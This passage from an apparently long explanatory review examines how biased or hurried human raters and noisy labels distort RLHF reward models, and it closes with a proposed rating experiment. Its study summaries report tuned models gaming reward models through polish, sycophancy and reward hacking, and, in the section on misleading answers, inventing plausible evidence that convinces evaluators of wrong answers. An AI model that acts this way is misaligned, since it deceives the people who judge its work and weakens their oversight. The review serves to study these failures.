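where both the covariance and the average are over the original model's responses. So tuning makes flagged responses more common if they carry more than their share of the weight that the reward model gives to high scores. The effect is small when the original model almost never, or almost always, writes flagged responses, because the flag then hardly varies. For light tuning, the condition is simpler: the flagged responses must have a higher average score than the rest.

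Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in scores back to the raters. They use mixed pairs, in which only one response has the flag, because only these pairs directly compare flagged and unflagged responses. For each mixed pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the flagged response, then average over the pairs. If a Bradley–Terry model can fit the preferences exactly, this average equals the difference in average scores between the two groups.

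This average can be negative even when flawed letters win most comparisons. Suppose raters choose each of nine flawed letters over a sound one 60% of the time, but choose a tenth, which contains an obvious blunder, only 2% of the time. The flawed letters win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds is −0.02 because the tenth letter's strongly negative value outweighs the small positive values of the other nine. Very light tuning would therefore make flawed letters slightly rarer.

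Stronger tuning would have the opposite effect. If half the letters were flawed at first and all the sound ones had the same score, tuning with λ = 1 would raise the flawed share to 57%. The letter with the blunder would almost disappear, and the narrowly preferred ones would take its place. Shapira and colleagues give counterexamples in which the win rate is misleading and others in which the effect changes direction as tuning gets stronger. A developer who checks only the average score gap could therefore miss the problem.

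They also found in experiments that the measured score gap predicted whether picking the best of several drafts would increase or reduce sycophancy. However, they used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers, and they warn that the gap may partly reflect an assertive or encouraging style rather than agreement itself.

### When fluency is easier to improve

Tuning can improve fluency more than reasoning even if raters care more about reasoning. Tuning can only steer a language model towards responses it sometimes writes, so a quality that varies a lot between drafts is easier to improve than one that hardly varies.

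Suppose that soundness and fluency vary independently across the original model's letters, each following a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2 units for soundness and 1 unit for fluency. Tuning with the formula above then raises the average of each quality by

weight × variance ÷ λ

With the attentive raters' weights, soundness rises by 2 × 0.04/λ = 0.08/λ units and fluency by 0.5 × 1/λ = 0.5/λ units. Fluency improves about six times as much, although these raters give soundness four times the weight.

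The reasoning hasn't got worse in this example, and a council would probably welcome the better prose. But soundness can fall if sounder drafts tend to be less fluent, as they may be when they contain more qualifications and comparisons. Average soundness changes by b_s times the variance of soundness plus b_f times its covariance with fluency, with the sum divided by λ. With attentive raters' weights, it falls only if the correlation between soundness and fluency is below −0.8, but with hurried raters' weights it falls at any correlation below about −0.07. In the debate posts that Gienapp and colleagues collected, scores for logic and style rose together, which would keep soundness from falling. It is less clear whether they also rise together across a modern model's drafts, nearly all of which read well.

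According to *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding rewards together with fixed weights can steer training towards the "easier or denser dimensions", even if each reward is meaningful. This supports the general point only by analogy, because the paper's rewards are separate signals, whereas a preference label mixes the rater's reasons from the start.

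### What the drift penalty does and does not prevent

The penalty is good at keeping a model away from strange text. Reward models learn from a limited range of responses, and a high score for text far outside that range may mean very little. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that scores need to be reliable for the responses tuning will push the model toward, not just fit the existing labels.

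The penalty offers much less protection against a flawed letter that the original model already writes. If that model wrote each of the two letters half the time, switching entirely to the flawed one would produce a drift of only ln 2, or 0.69. Switching entirely to a text that the original model writes once in a million tries would produce a drift of 13.8. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 points for the first change and 1.4 for the second, so a lead of 0.27 points outweighs the first penalty but not the second. Raising λ slows the move towards the flawed letter but cannot reverse it, and it also slows any genuine improvement.

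*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward-model errors that are occasionally enormous. If the errors have "heavy tails", meaning that huge errors aren't rare enough, some tuned models can get arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the original model, even with a KL penalty. If the errors have light tails, loosening the penalty can make the tuned model more useful. The reward models tested in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors. This is reassuring about rare, absurd responses, but less reassuring about a taste for polish that raters share. Neither of our two letters has an extreme score, and loosening the penalty still makes the flawed one more common.

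In some experiments, true quality rose at first and then fell as the model drifted further, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the peak depends partly on the size of the penalty. Stopping early can help when the reward model is right about the first improvements. The two-letter example has no early gain because the scores are wrong from the beginning.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every flagged response. The amount is just large enough to keep such responses from becoming more common than in the original model, and they prove that this changes the tuned model as little as possible. For the two letters, this amount is the 0.27-point gap. But the correction needs a reliable detector for the flagged behaviour during training. Penalising polish would also lower the scores of sound, well-written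 letters, so the detector would have to recognise flawed reasoning, which the hurried raters failed to do. Correcting for a known style cue, such as length, is easier, but *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* argues that a model can still exploit a single score through cues the developer didn't anticipate.

### A hypothesis about raters under strain

So far, this section has treated hurried raters as a separate group of people. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider how the same person's judgments might change with working conditions. They define a rater's state broadly enough to include attention, but they hypothesize that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

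Their model of the labels is the same mixture as in the example above:

observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the usual probability of preferring a response, f is the share of labels that raters give in the altered state, and δ is how much that state changes the probability. For the school-street pair, p₀ is 0.82 and δ is −0.55, so the two responses tie at f = 0.58. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use smaller illustrative values. If a fifth of the labels come from raters whose preference has shifted by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves from 50% to 53% and the score gap changes by 0.12. Tuning with λ = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3.

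They add that the judgments of raters who share a vendor, a schedule and difficult material may shift together. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the labels would be only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the lean harder to measure without changing its average size, but it can affect majority votes. In a pool with 40% hurried raters, a majority of five raters drawn at random chooses the plain letter 68% of the time. If all five are in the same state because they work the same hours, this falls to 62%.

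Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, not evidence that the effect exists. The reports of strain they cite come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. One of their five predictions is that preference for unconditional validation will grow with a rater's exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires companies' internal records. Their proposed audit would give public models 200 prompts, some about trauma or loneliness and some neutral, and check whether the emotional style of the answers varies as predicted. The pilot would test only whether their measures of style work, since differences between models could have many other causes.

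Some of their reasoning also applies to hurried raters. They point out that testing a reward model on held-out labels won't reveal a bias if the affected raters also supplied those labels. They also suggest checking whether raters' preferences change over a working session, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. Stable preferences would count against their hypothesis, and probably against a strong effect of fatigue too.

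### How much depends on the assumptions

The example assumes that each response has one score, which isn't strictly true in a mixed pool because each group of raters has its own scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the other responses in the data. Whether the plain letter outranks the Harwick letter can therefore depend on which other letters raters saw.

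The flawed Harwick letter overtakes the plain letter at 58% hurried raters only when raters compare just those two letters. Suppose that they also compare both with four others, all as plain as the plain letter but two units sounder. Attentive raters reject both original letters nearly every time, so these comparisons give little evidence of which of the two they prefer. Hurried raters still choose the Harwick letter over a sounder one half the time, but the plain letter only 27% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the Harwick letter overtakes the plain one once hurried raters make up 33% of the pool. If the four extra letters are instead as flawed as the Harwick letter but two units more fluent, the threshold rises to 78%.

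Borda count also ignores how strongly each group feels. If a few careful raters consider a flaw decisive but most others mildly prefer the smoother text, the smoother text can still win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of responses from pooled comparisons alone. They propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one, which can help show when raters applied different standards. It would do little to detect that all the raters were hurried, because they would be applying the same standard.

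Having only two kinds of rater in the example affects predictions about other texts, but not the score gap for a single pair, which depends only on the pool's average preference. A pool with 58% hurried raters and a pool in which everyone tosses a coin both produce a tie between our two letters, but only the first would reliably prefer a letter that was both sound and polished. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that methods that average over such hidden differences can't use information about which labels came from the same person, which is needed to tell these pools apart.

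Adding the two cues together is probably the least realistic assumption. Readers may give up on a clumsy letter before they reach its evidence. Polish would then raise the score of a sound letter more than that of a flawed one, and tuning would more strongly favor letters with both qualities. Smooth prose may instead make readers less likely to check the argument, in which case polish would help flawed letters more. A conflict pair can't distinguish between these possibilities, because neither of its letters is both sound and polished.

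## Training experiments: what models learn from raters' preferences

Researchers can test parts of this theory by reversing a known share of the labels in a public dataset and training a model on the result. They usually choose which labels to reverse at random. Some recent experiments concentrate the reversals on particular kinds of pair. This is closer to what hurried raters might do, but it still differs considerably from raters sharing a preference for polished fallacies. Other studies train models on ordinary human judgments and then check what the models learned.

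### Labels flipped at random

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training labels at random. Wu measured accuracy as the share of 8,552 pairs with unflipped labels in which a model gave the higher score to the response the original rater had chosen. Flipping 10% of the training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Its accuracy was above 61% with 30% flipped and no better than chance with 50% flipped.

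The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much sooner, halving at a flip rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts something similar. When raters are almost evenly split on a pair, flipping a share s of the labels multiplies the learned gap by about 1 − 2s, so the gap halves at a flip rate of 25%.

Wu regards the shrinking gap as hidden damage because a developer who checks only accuracy would miss it. But if every gap shrinks by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. Halving all the scores has the same effect on tuning as doubling λ, so a developer could compensate by lowering λ.

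Changes in the ranking are harder to repair. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of the pairs must have changed from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

To see how flipped labels affect the text a user would receive, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%. The corrupted models still gave their picks higher scores when they had more responses to choose from. Such a rise is no evidence that the writing has improved, because the highest of 64 scores can't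 be lower than the highest of the first four, even if the scores are meaningless.

Wu found that the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. (For 50%, the main text gives 0.39 and the appendix 0.16.) This doesn't fit the simple theory that random flips should weaken every preference equally. Perhaps a model can still learn a simple cue like length from noisy labels but fail to learn subtler qualities. If so, random errors could make a reward model rely more on style even when the raters have no such bias.

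*Beyond Binary Preferences* hints at the same problem. When the share of random labels rose from 25% to 50%, the reward model's score on safety questions barely changed (0.885 to 0.878), but its score on reasoning questions fell from 0.722 to 0.619. These figures are erratic, since the reasoning score was back at 0.724 with 75% random labels, but the paper also concludes that reasoning may benefit more from clean labels. A random label is right half the time, so making 50% of labels random flips only about 25% of them.

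The labels used in all these comparisons also contain errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that noisy preferences are widespread in public datasets, regardless of who annotated them. Wu's 50 crowd raters agreed with the HH-RLHF labels on only 56% of pairs. The experiments show how well a reward model preserves the original raters' preferences, including any bias those raters shared.

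### Flips concentrated on certain pairs

Rating errors probably cluster on difficult pairs, so Wu also flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps and, separately, on the 30% with the largest. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, and the smaller model then ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Flipping the clearest pairs changed the ranking of 23%, not much more than the 20% for random flips at the same rate.

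A rater could easily find a conflict pair close, because one letter is better reasoned and the other is more polished. But a pair can also be close because its two responses are equally good, and Wu chose the pairs by score gap, without regard to style.

The same paper reports an experiment on the raters themselves. Fifty crowd raters each compared 20 pairs and explained some of their choices. Four times, the page that asked for an explanation showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. Raters didn't object to 91% of these swaps. Some praised details of the response they had rejected, which makes raters' explanations weaker evidence of why they chose a text. The 91% isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong, since nobody swaps responses in ordinary rating work.

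Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that distractions and other outside influences corrupt some labels more than others. To imitate this, they assigned each pair a probability of error based on features such as the length of the responses and how predictable their wording was, then flipped the labels where that probability was high enough. They then trained models with Direct Preference Optimization. The table shows the results for a small model, Pythia 1B, on two datasets. "Win rate" is how often another language model preferred the tuned model's answers to the untuned model's, with ties counting as half.

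| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the answers. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 5 points, but the tuned model went from winning most comparisons to losing most of them. On UltraFeedback, the win rate recovered when 30% of the labels were flipped, while accuracy kept falling.

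The damage looks worse than in Wu's experiment with random flips, but the models, data and training methods differ, and the main results don't include random flips at the same rates. The rule for simulating errors uses the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference between them, not which one is longer. It can therefore make errors more common on long or unequal pairs, but it doesn't represent a rater who consistently favours the longer or smoother text.

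A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) comes closer to such a rater. It compares random flips with flips concentrated along a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features followed bell curves, training recovered the right relative weights with both kinds of flips. So errors that depend on an irrelevant feature don't necessarily distort the ranking. In the paper's more demanding test, which used skewed features, its own correction had the lowest error.

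That correction also reversed between 27% and 85% of flipped labels, depending on how clear-cut the pairs were, and 98% to 99% of the labels it reversed had in fact been flipped. No method could undo flips on close calls, presumably because either label is plausible there.

### Answers that sound right when they are wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. For each question about a long passage, the model chose between two answers and wrote a short argument for its choice. Because the questions had known answers, the researchers could tell when a convincing argument supported a wrong answer.

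The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B, now several generations old, separately with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments for answers to this kind of question. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

The researchers then hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the model's answers from before and after tuning. The evaluators didn't know which version had written an answer, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. They had three minutes per question and used all of it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so the evaluators could look for evidence in a passage but not read it through.

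| | Task-specific reward model: before | After | General reward model: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 41.0% | 65.1% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Share of all judgments that were wrong | 42.9% | 58.5% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning. Overall, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose by 6.0 percentage points after tuning with the task-specific reward model and by 9.4 with the general one, although the model got hardly any more questions right.

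Evaluators who had only become more lenient would have accepted more right answers too. If the model's accuracy had not changed, the figures would imply that evaluators accepted slightly more right answers after tuning with the general reward model, but fewer after tuning with the task-specific one. In the second case, their judgments would have been less accurate than random guessing.

The evaluators' written reasons suggest how the tuned model convinced them. Both versions invented evidence, but the tuned model's inventions were more plausible. It also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original sometimes switched answers partway through. The tuned model's causal fallacies were subtler too. The letter about Harwick resembles the tuned model's arguments, since it is specific, consistent and mistaken about a cause.

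Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their study can't show how much hurry contributed to the rise in false positives. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from people whom other researchers had told to do their best with no time limit. The rise therefore didn't require hurried labels, though evaluators given more than three minutes might have caught more errors.

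As a control, the researchers rewarded the model only for choosing the correct answer, regardless of the argument it gave, and had people evaluate its answers to 160 of the questions. The model became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the reward models. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This suggests that the learned reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise in false positives. But the control reward was accurate and also did not depend on the argument, so the experiment doesn't show what an accurate reward for arguments would do.

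In a parallel experiment on computer programs, false positives rose similarly, from 29.6% to 47.9%. The size of the effect could be quite different for current models, which would get fewer of these questions wrong but could probably defend a wrong answer better.

### Style cues in reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, vagueness and flattery, meaning excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to tone the feature down again. Comparing the two rewritten versions helps separate the effect of the feature from the effect of rewriting.

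Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data. On average, the models' choices differed from the majority's on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half, which is worse than chance.

Some of this disagreement may be an artefact of the researchers' formula, which counts anything other than a majority for the exaggerated version as a preference for the toned-down one, even though raters could call a pair a tie. A reward model almost never gives two texts exactly the same score, so the formula marks it down for scoring the exaggerated version higher even when raters saw no difference.

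Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one response in a pair used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, and when only one used structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of 0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that reward models may turn slight patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

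The models may not have exaggerated the pattern as much as this suggests, because the study counts which text scored higher, not by how much. A 54.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.18, but if two texts differ only in jargon, a reward model with even that small a preference will score the jargon-filled one higher every time. The practical worry remains, because a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring draft would still get the jargon.

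The researchers point out that people may also have disliked jargon more in the rewritten pairs because it stood out there. For every feature except vagueness, they asked raters to justify each choice in writing and limited them to three pairs per study, so these raters may have been more careful than those who produced the training data. Fluency is not one of the five features, and the researchers did not plant reasoning errors in any of the texts.

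### Correcting the labels or the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. When neither response in a pair showed a feature, they had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response and kept the original choice as the better one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the original models had not favoured those features more than people did.

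Developers could adapt this method to reasoning. They could take the plain letter about Mill Lane, delete the comparison with the other four towns, polish the rest and mark the original as better. Raters wouldn't have to find the flaw, because the developer put it there. But the reward model might learn to detect only missing comparisons.

A cheaper approach is to look for wrong labels in the existing data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength improved the reward model on validation data. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers flipped the labels that a model disagreed with, about 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a set of summaries. Models trained on the changed labels improved more over their starting point than models trained on the originals. These results seem to conflict with Wu's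 finding that flipping low-margin pairs was harmful, perhaps because Wu flipped close calls while the other researchers flipped labels that looked wrong.

This approach could backfire if most raters share a bias. In a pool with 70% hurried raters, the reward model scores the letter about Harwick higher, so the labels that favour the plain letter would look like mistakes. Flipping them would make the data more consistent but less accurate. Validation on labels from the same pool would still show an improvement.

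Xu and colleagues don't simply flip suspicious labels. They estimate each label's probability of being wrong, ε, and fit the model to

observed preference = (1 − ε) × true preference + ε × (1 − true preference)

A label with ε = 0.5 then has no influence, and one with a higher ε counts in favour of the other response. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the method raised Pythia's accuracy from 51.9% to 70.8%. It relies on the model learning general patterns early in training, before it memorises individual errors. But if most raters favour polish, that preference is one of the general patterns the model learns.

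Developers need information from outside the pool of raters to correct a bias the raters share. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes combining noisy labels with a few clean ones. In its safety experiments, every noise-corrected reward model produced a safer language model than ordinary training did. On one test, an existing correction method raised the safety score from 0.287 to 0.443, and the paper's own method did best overall. For persuasive writing, people trained to analyse arguments could supply the clean labels. It is less clear that a few would be enough, because flaws of reasoning vary widely.

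Developers could also try to detect misleading answers from the language model's internal activity, which might provide the detector that Shapira and colleagues' correction needs. Wen and colleagues tested such a detector and found that it worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to insert flaws, but did little better than chance on the model tuned with RLHF.

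### A model that judges its own arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet rewarded a model directly for argument quality. The rewards came from the model's own judgments, with no human labels, so the study is only indirect evidence about human raters.

A small version of Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments at a time about moral dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, with instructions based on the 15-dimension taxonomy, and the researchers used its overall preferences as the reward. To check its judgments, they had it compare 15,000 pairs of arguments from Gretz and colleagues' collection. In 33.5% of pairs, its choice changed with the order or it called a tie. In 78.5% of the rest, it chose the argument that the crowd had scored higher.

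Training made the model's language more categorical. On its second pass through the dilemmas, it used "must" and "should" more than on its first, and "because", "though" and "even if" less. Of all the features that changed consistently, the reward favoured words like "must" and "should" most strongly. But words such as "may" and "might" also became more common, and the researchers describe the new style as decisive rather than dogmatic. Hosking and colleagues also tentatively found that RLHF makes model outputs more assertive.

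The model became more confident, but its judgment did not improve. When the researchers swapped the order of the options in ambiguous moral questions, it reversed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also became slightly more willing to accept a user's framing of a problem.

A loss of 3 points is small, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once, so the 95% interval (1.5 to 4.8 points) reflects differences between fables but not between training runs. Two variants of the training also produced more consistent verdicts without better judgment. But finding the moral of a fable is a different skill from arguing soundly, and no human evaluated the trained model's arguments, so they could have become better or worse.

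The study also shows how a correction for style can fail. The judge preferred longer arguments, so the researchers penalised each argument for being longer than the others in its group of eight. This removed the advantage of length within a group, but the average answer still grew from 780 to 1,078 words. The penalty has no effect when all eight arguments get longer together.

### Training for attitude change

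Developers who want persuasive text could reward models for how much their text changes people's opinions, rather than for ratings of its quality. Wu cites Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as evidence that post-training can make models substantially persuasive on political subjects.

Suppose a model developer asks residents how strongly they support closing Mill Lane, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they read one of the two letters. If the plain letter raises support by 3 points and the letter about Harwick raises it by 5, a reward model trained on these results should score the letter about Harwick higher, even if every careful rater says the plain letter argues better. Nobody has made a rating error, so giving raters more time or better instructions would not change the result.

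Such a reward also encourages factual accuracy only to the extent that accuracy persuades. An invented injury count would score as high as a real one if readers believed both equally, and higher if it were more dramatic. A developer would have to check factual claims separately and penalise false ones.

Quality ratings are no more reliable as a measure of persuasion. In Hornikx and colleagues' experiment, people rated the better-supported arguments higher but were no more inclined to agree with the claims. A model tuned on such ratings could learn to write better arguments without becoming more persuasive.

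## How to measure what raters respond to

The missing experiment on hurried raters needs four versions of each letter, pairing a sound or flawed argument with plain or polished prose. The researcher knows in advance which arguments are sound, so the raters' choices show how much they credit reasoning and how much they credit prose. A developer can also use the letters to test a training course or a new question on the rating form.

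### Writing and checking the texts

The plain letter about Mill Lane rules out a rival explanation with the sentence "None of the eight towns put in speed cameras or changed a speed limit in that time." A flawed version could replace that sentence with "The four that closed their roads all put in speed cameras there in the same month." The two letters would have the same length, conclusion and injury counts, but the flawed one would credit the closures with a drop in injuries that the cameras may have caused. This comparison is better controlled than the original one, in which the Harwick letter used a different town and different figures.

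Adding a flaw to a letter's argument nearly always requires changing at least one fact, and the change must not make the policy itself less attractive. If the flawed letter said that the closures had annoyed residents, raters could reject it without judging its reasoning, as readers of the weak exam newsletters could.

An editor or a language model then polishes both letters under the same instructions. Polishing can alter the reasoning. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models add emotional language to fallacious arguments, and the original fallacy survived in 89% of the rewrites. An editor can also add a causal claim by changing "injuries fell after the closures" to "the closures cut injuries".

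Rewriting may also introduce unintended changes, so it is safer to rewrite the plain versions too. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring how a reward model responds to a single attribute, uses such "rewrites of rewrites". Keeping the length equal takes care. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model make a vague answer precise, they told it to keep roughly the same length by going deeper into one point, but that instruction would not work here because it adds content.

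Flawed letters may share wording that isn't itself a flaw but still distinguishes them from sound ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) looks for such clues with two simple classifiers, one using only the frequencies of 150 function words and the other using only measures such as sentence length and punctuation. A researcher could train similar classifiers on letters about some topics and test them on letters about others. If the classifiers can identify the flawed letters, raters might be able to do so without following the argument.

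At least three people trained in argument analysis should then read the letters without a time limit, judge independently whether the reasons support the conclusion, and write down any flaw they see. These notes matter because an expert may reject a letter for a reason the researcher did not intend. Polish could sway experts too, so different experts should read the plain and polished versions of the same argument.

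Many items will probably fail this check. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri dropped every argument that any of their three experts found hard to assess, or on which one expert took the opposite view from the other two. They kept 53 of 63 fallacies but only 29 of 57 reasonable arguments. It is apparently easier to write an argument that experts agree is bad than one they agree is good.

A separate group of readers, who never judge the reasoning, should confirm that the polished versions are easier to read. They can compare two versions of the same letter. The *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) similarly holds a research paper's content constant and builds a scale of style from pairwise comparisons. These readers should also say which version sounds more confident or more technical. If the polished letters differ from the plain ones in those respects too,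 the experiment will measure the combined effect of several cues.

### Six pairs from four letters

The four letters on a topic make six pairs. The table shows how often raters would choose the first text in each pair, using the invented weights from the theory section. Attentive raters give soundness a weight of 2 and fluency 0.5, while hurried raters give soundness 0.5 and fluency 1.5.

| First text | Second text | Attentive raters choose first | Hurried raters choose first |
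|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, plain | Flawed, polished | 82% | 27% |
| Sound, polished | Flawed, plain | 92% | 88% |
| Sound, polished | Flawed, polished | 88% | 62% |
| Sound, plain | Flawed, plain | 88% | 62% |
| Sound, polished | Sound, plain | 62% | 82% |
| Flawed, polished | Flawed, plain | 62% | 82% |

The conflict pair in the top row separates the two groups by 55 percentage points, compared with 4 for the ordinary pair below it. A researcher with little money should therefore spend most of it on conflict pairs.

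But a result of 27% on conflict pairs could also come from raters with a weight of 2 for soundness and 3 for fluency. These raters follow the argument as well as the attentive raters do, but care more about prose. When both letters are equally polished, they would choose the sound one 88% of the time, compared with only 62% for the hurried raters. More time might help the hurried raters, while those who care more about prose probably need a clearer question.

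Each rater should see only one pair per topic, because a rater who has seen both versions of the sentence about cameras will know which sentence to check. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) show how to rotate the material in *Label Over Logic?*. They chose one fallacious and one sound comment on each of 48 news articles. Each participant rated 32 comments, half of them fallacious, and each article appeared with both kinds of comment across the sets.

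The study's 505 American participants saw the comments under one of four labels, such as "written by human", or under no label. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with the human label and 2.40 with none, while sound comments received similar ratings under every label. The label was unrelated to the reasoning, and polish might have the same effect. However, the comments came from an existing collection, so the sound and fallacious ones may have differed in other respects. The participants had also just read an introduction to logical fallacies, which few crowd raters get.

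### Assigning raters to conditions

Researchers should randomly assign raters to one of three conditions: three minutes per pair, twenty seconds per pair, or three minutes per pair while doing a second task, such as counting tones. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and interest, whereas raters who work fast or slowly by choice may differ in both.

Researchers should pay raters by the session, because a fixed amount per judgment gives even those with three minutes a reason to hurry. The main analysis should keep all raters in their assigned condition, even those who had three minutes and used ten seconds. Researchers should also report how many raters quit. If the twenty-second limit drives away slow readers, the results from the remaining raters will understate the harm of hurrying.

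The wording of the question can change the result. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, emotional rewriting lowered people's accuracy at spotting a fallacy by 5.5% in relative terms, and their score for naming its type by 14.5%, but raised ratings of convincingness only slightly. A developer interested in reasoning should ask raters which letter gives better reasons for its conclusion. The developer could also ask another random group the usual question to see how much the wording matters.

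### A regression for the choices

Logistic regression can estimate the weights from all six kinds of pair together:

log-odds of choosing the left letter = a + B_s × ΔS + B_f × ΔF + b_sf × ΔSF

ΔS is 1 if only the left letter is sound, −1 if only the right one is, and 0 if both or neither are. ΔF is defined the same way for polish. ΔSF is 1 if only the left letter is both sound and polished, −1 if only the right one is, and 0 otherwise. The constant a measures raters' tendency, if any, to choose the left letter regardless of its content. Without a and the last term, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with two cues.

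The two main weights depend on the conditions and also vary between people and topics:

B_s = b_s + s_time × T + s_task × D + rater's deviation + topic's deviation

B_f = b_f + f_time × T + f_task × D + rater's deviation + topic's deviation

T is 1 under the short limit and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 with the second task and 0 otherwise. The deviations account for differences in how many flaws people catch and in how easy each flaw is to catch. For the invented raters in the table, b_s is 2, b_f is 0.5, s_time is −1.5 and f_time is 1.

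These terms can distinguish a weaker grasp of the reasoning (negative s_time) from a greater influence of polish (positive f_time). If hurried raters just click at random more often, both weights will shrink towards zero by about the same proportion.

The coefficient on the last term in the main equation, b_sf, is positive if polish helps sound letters more than flawed ones and negative if it helps flawed letters more. Conflict pairs alone could not show this difference.

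The topic deviations are easy to omit, which can make the results look far more certain than they are. Ten thousand judgments about three topics show precisely how people read those three topics but give little evidence about how they would read another, so a study like this needs dozens of topics.

### How many judgments

Suppose that raters with plenty of time choose the sound letter in 75% of conflict pairs and the researcher wants to detect a fall to 65% under the short limit. With the customary 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the approximate number of independent judgments per condition is

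(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35] ÷ (0.75 − 0.65)²

This comes to 325, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 330.

Judgments by the same rater are not independent, however. The formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to raters who share working conditions also works for judgments that share a rater. If each rater gives n judgments with a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

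1 + (n − 1) × ρ

If each rater makes 20 judgments and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each condition needs about 950 judgments from 48 raters. If each rater makes five judgments, the factor drops to 1.4 and about 460 judgments are enough, but they must come from more than 90 raters. Differences between topics can raise these numbers further, although showing the same pairs in every condition reduces this effect.

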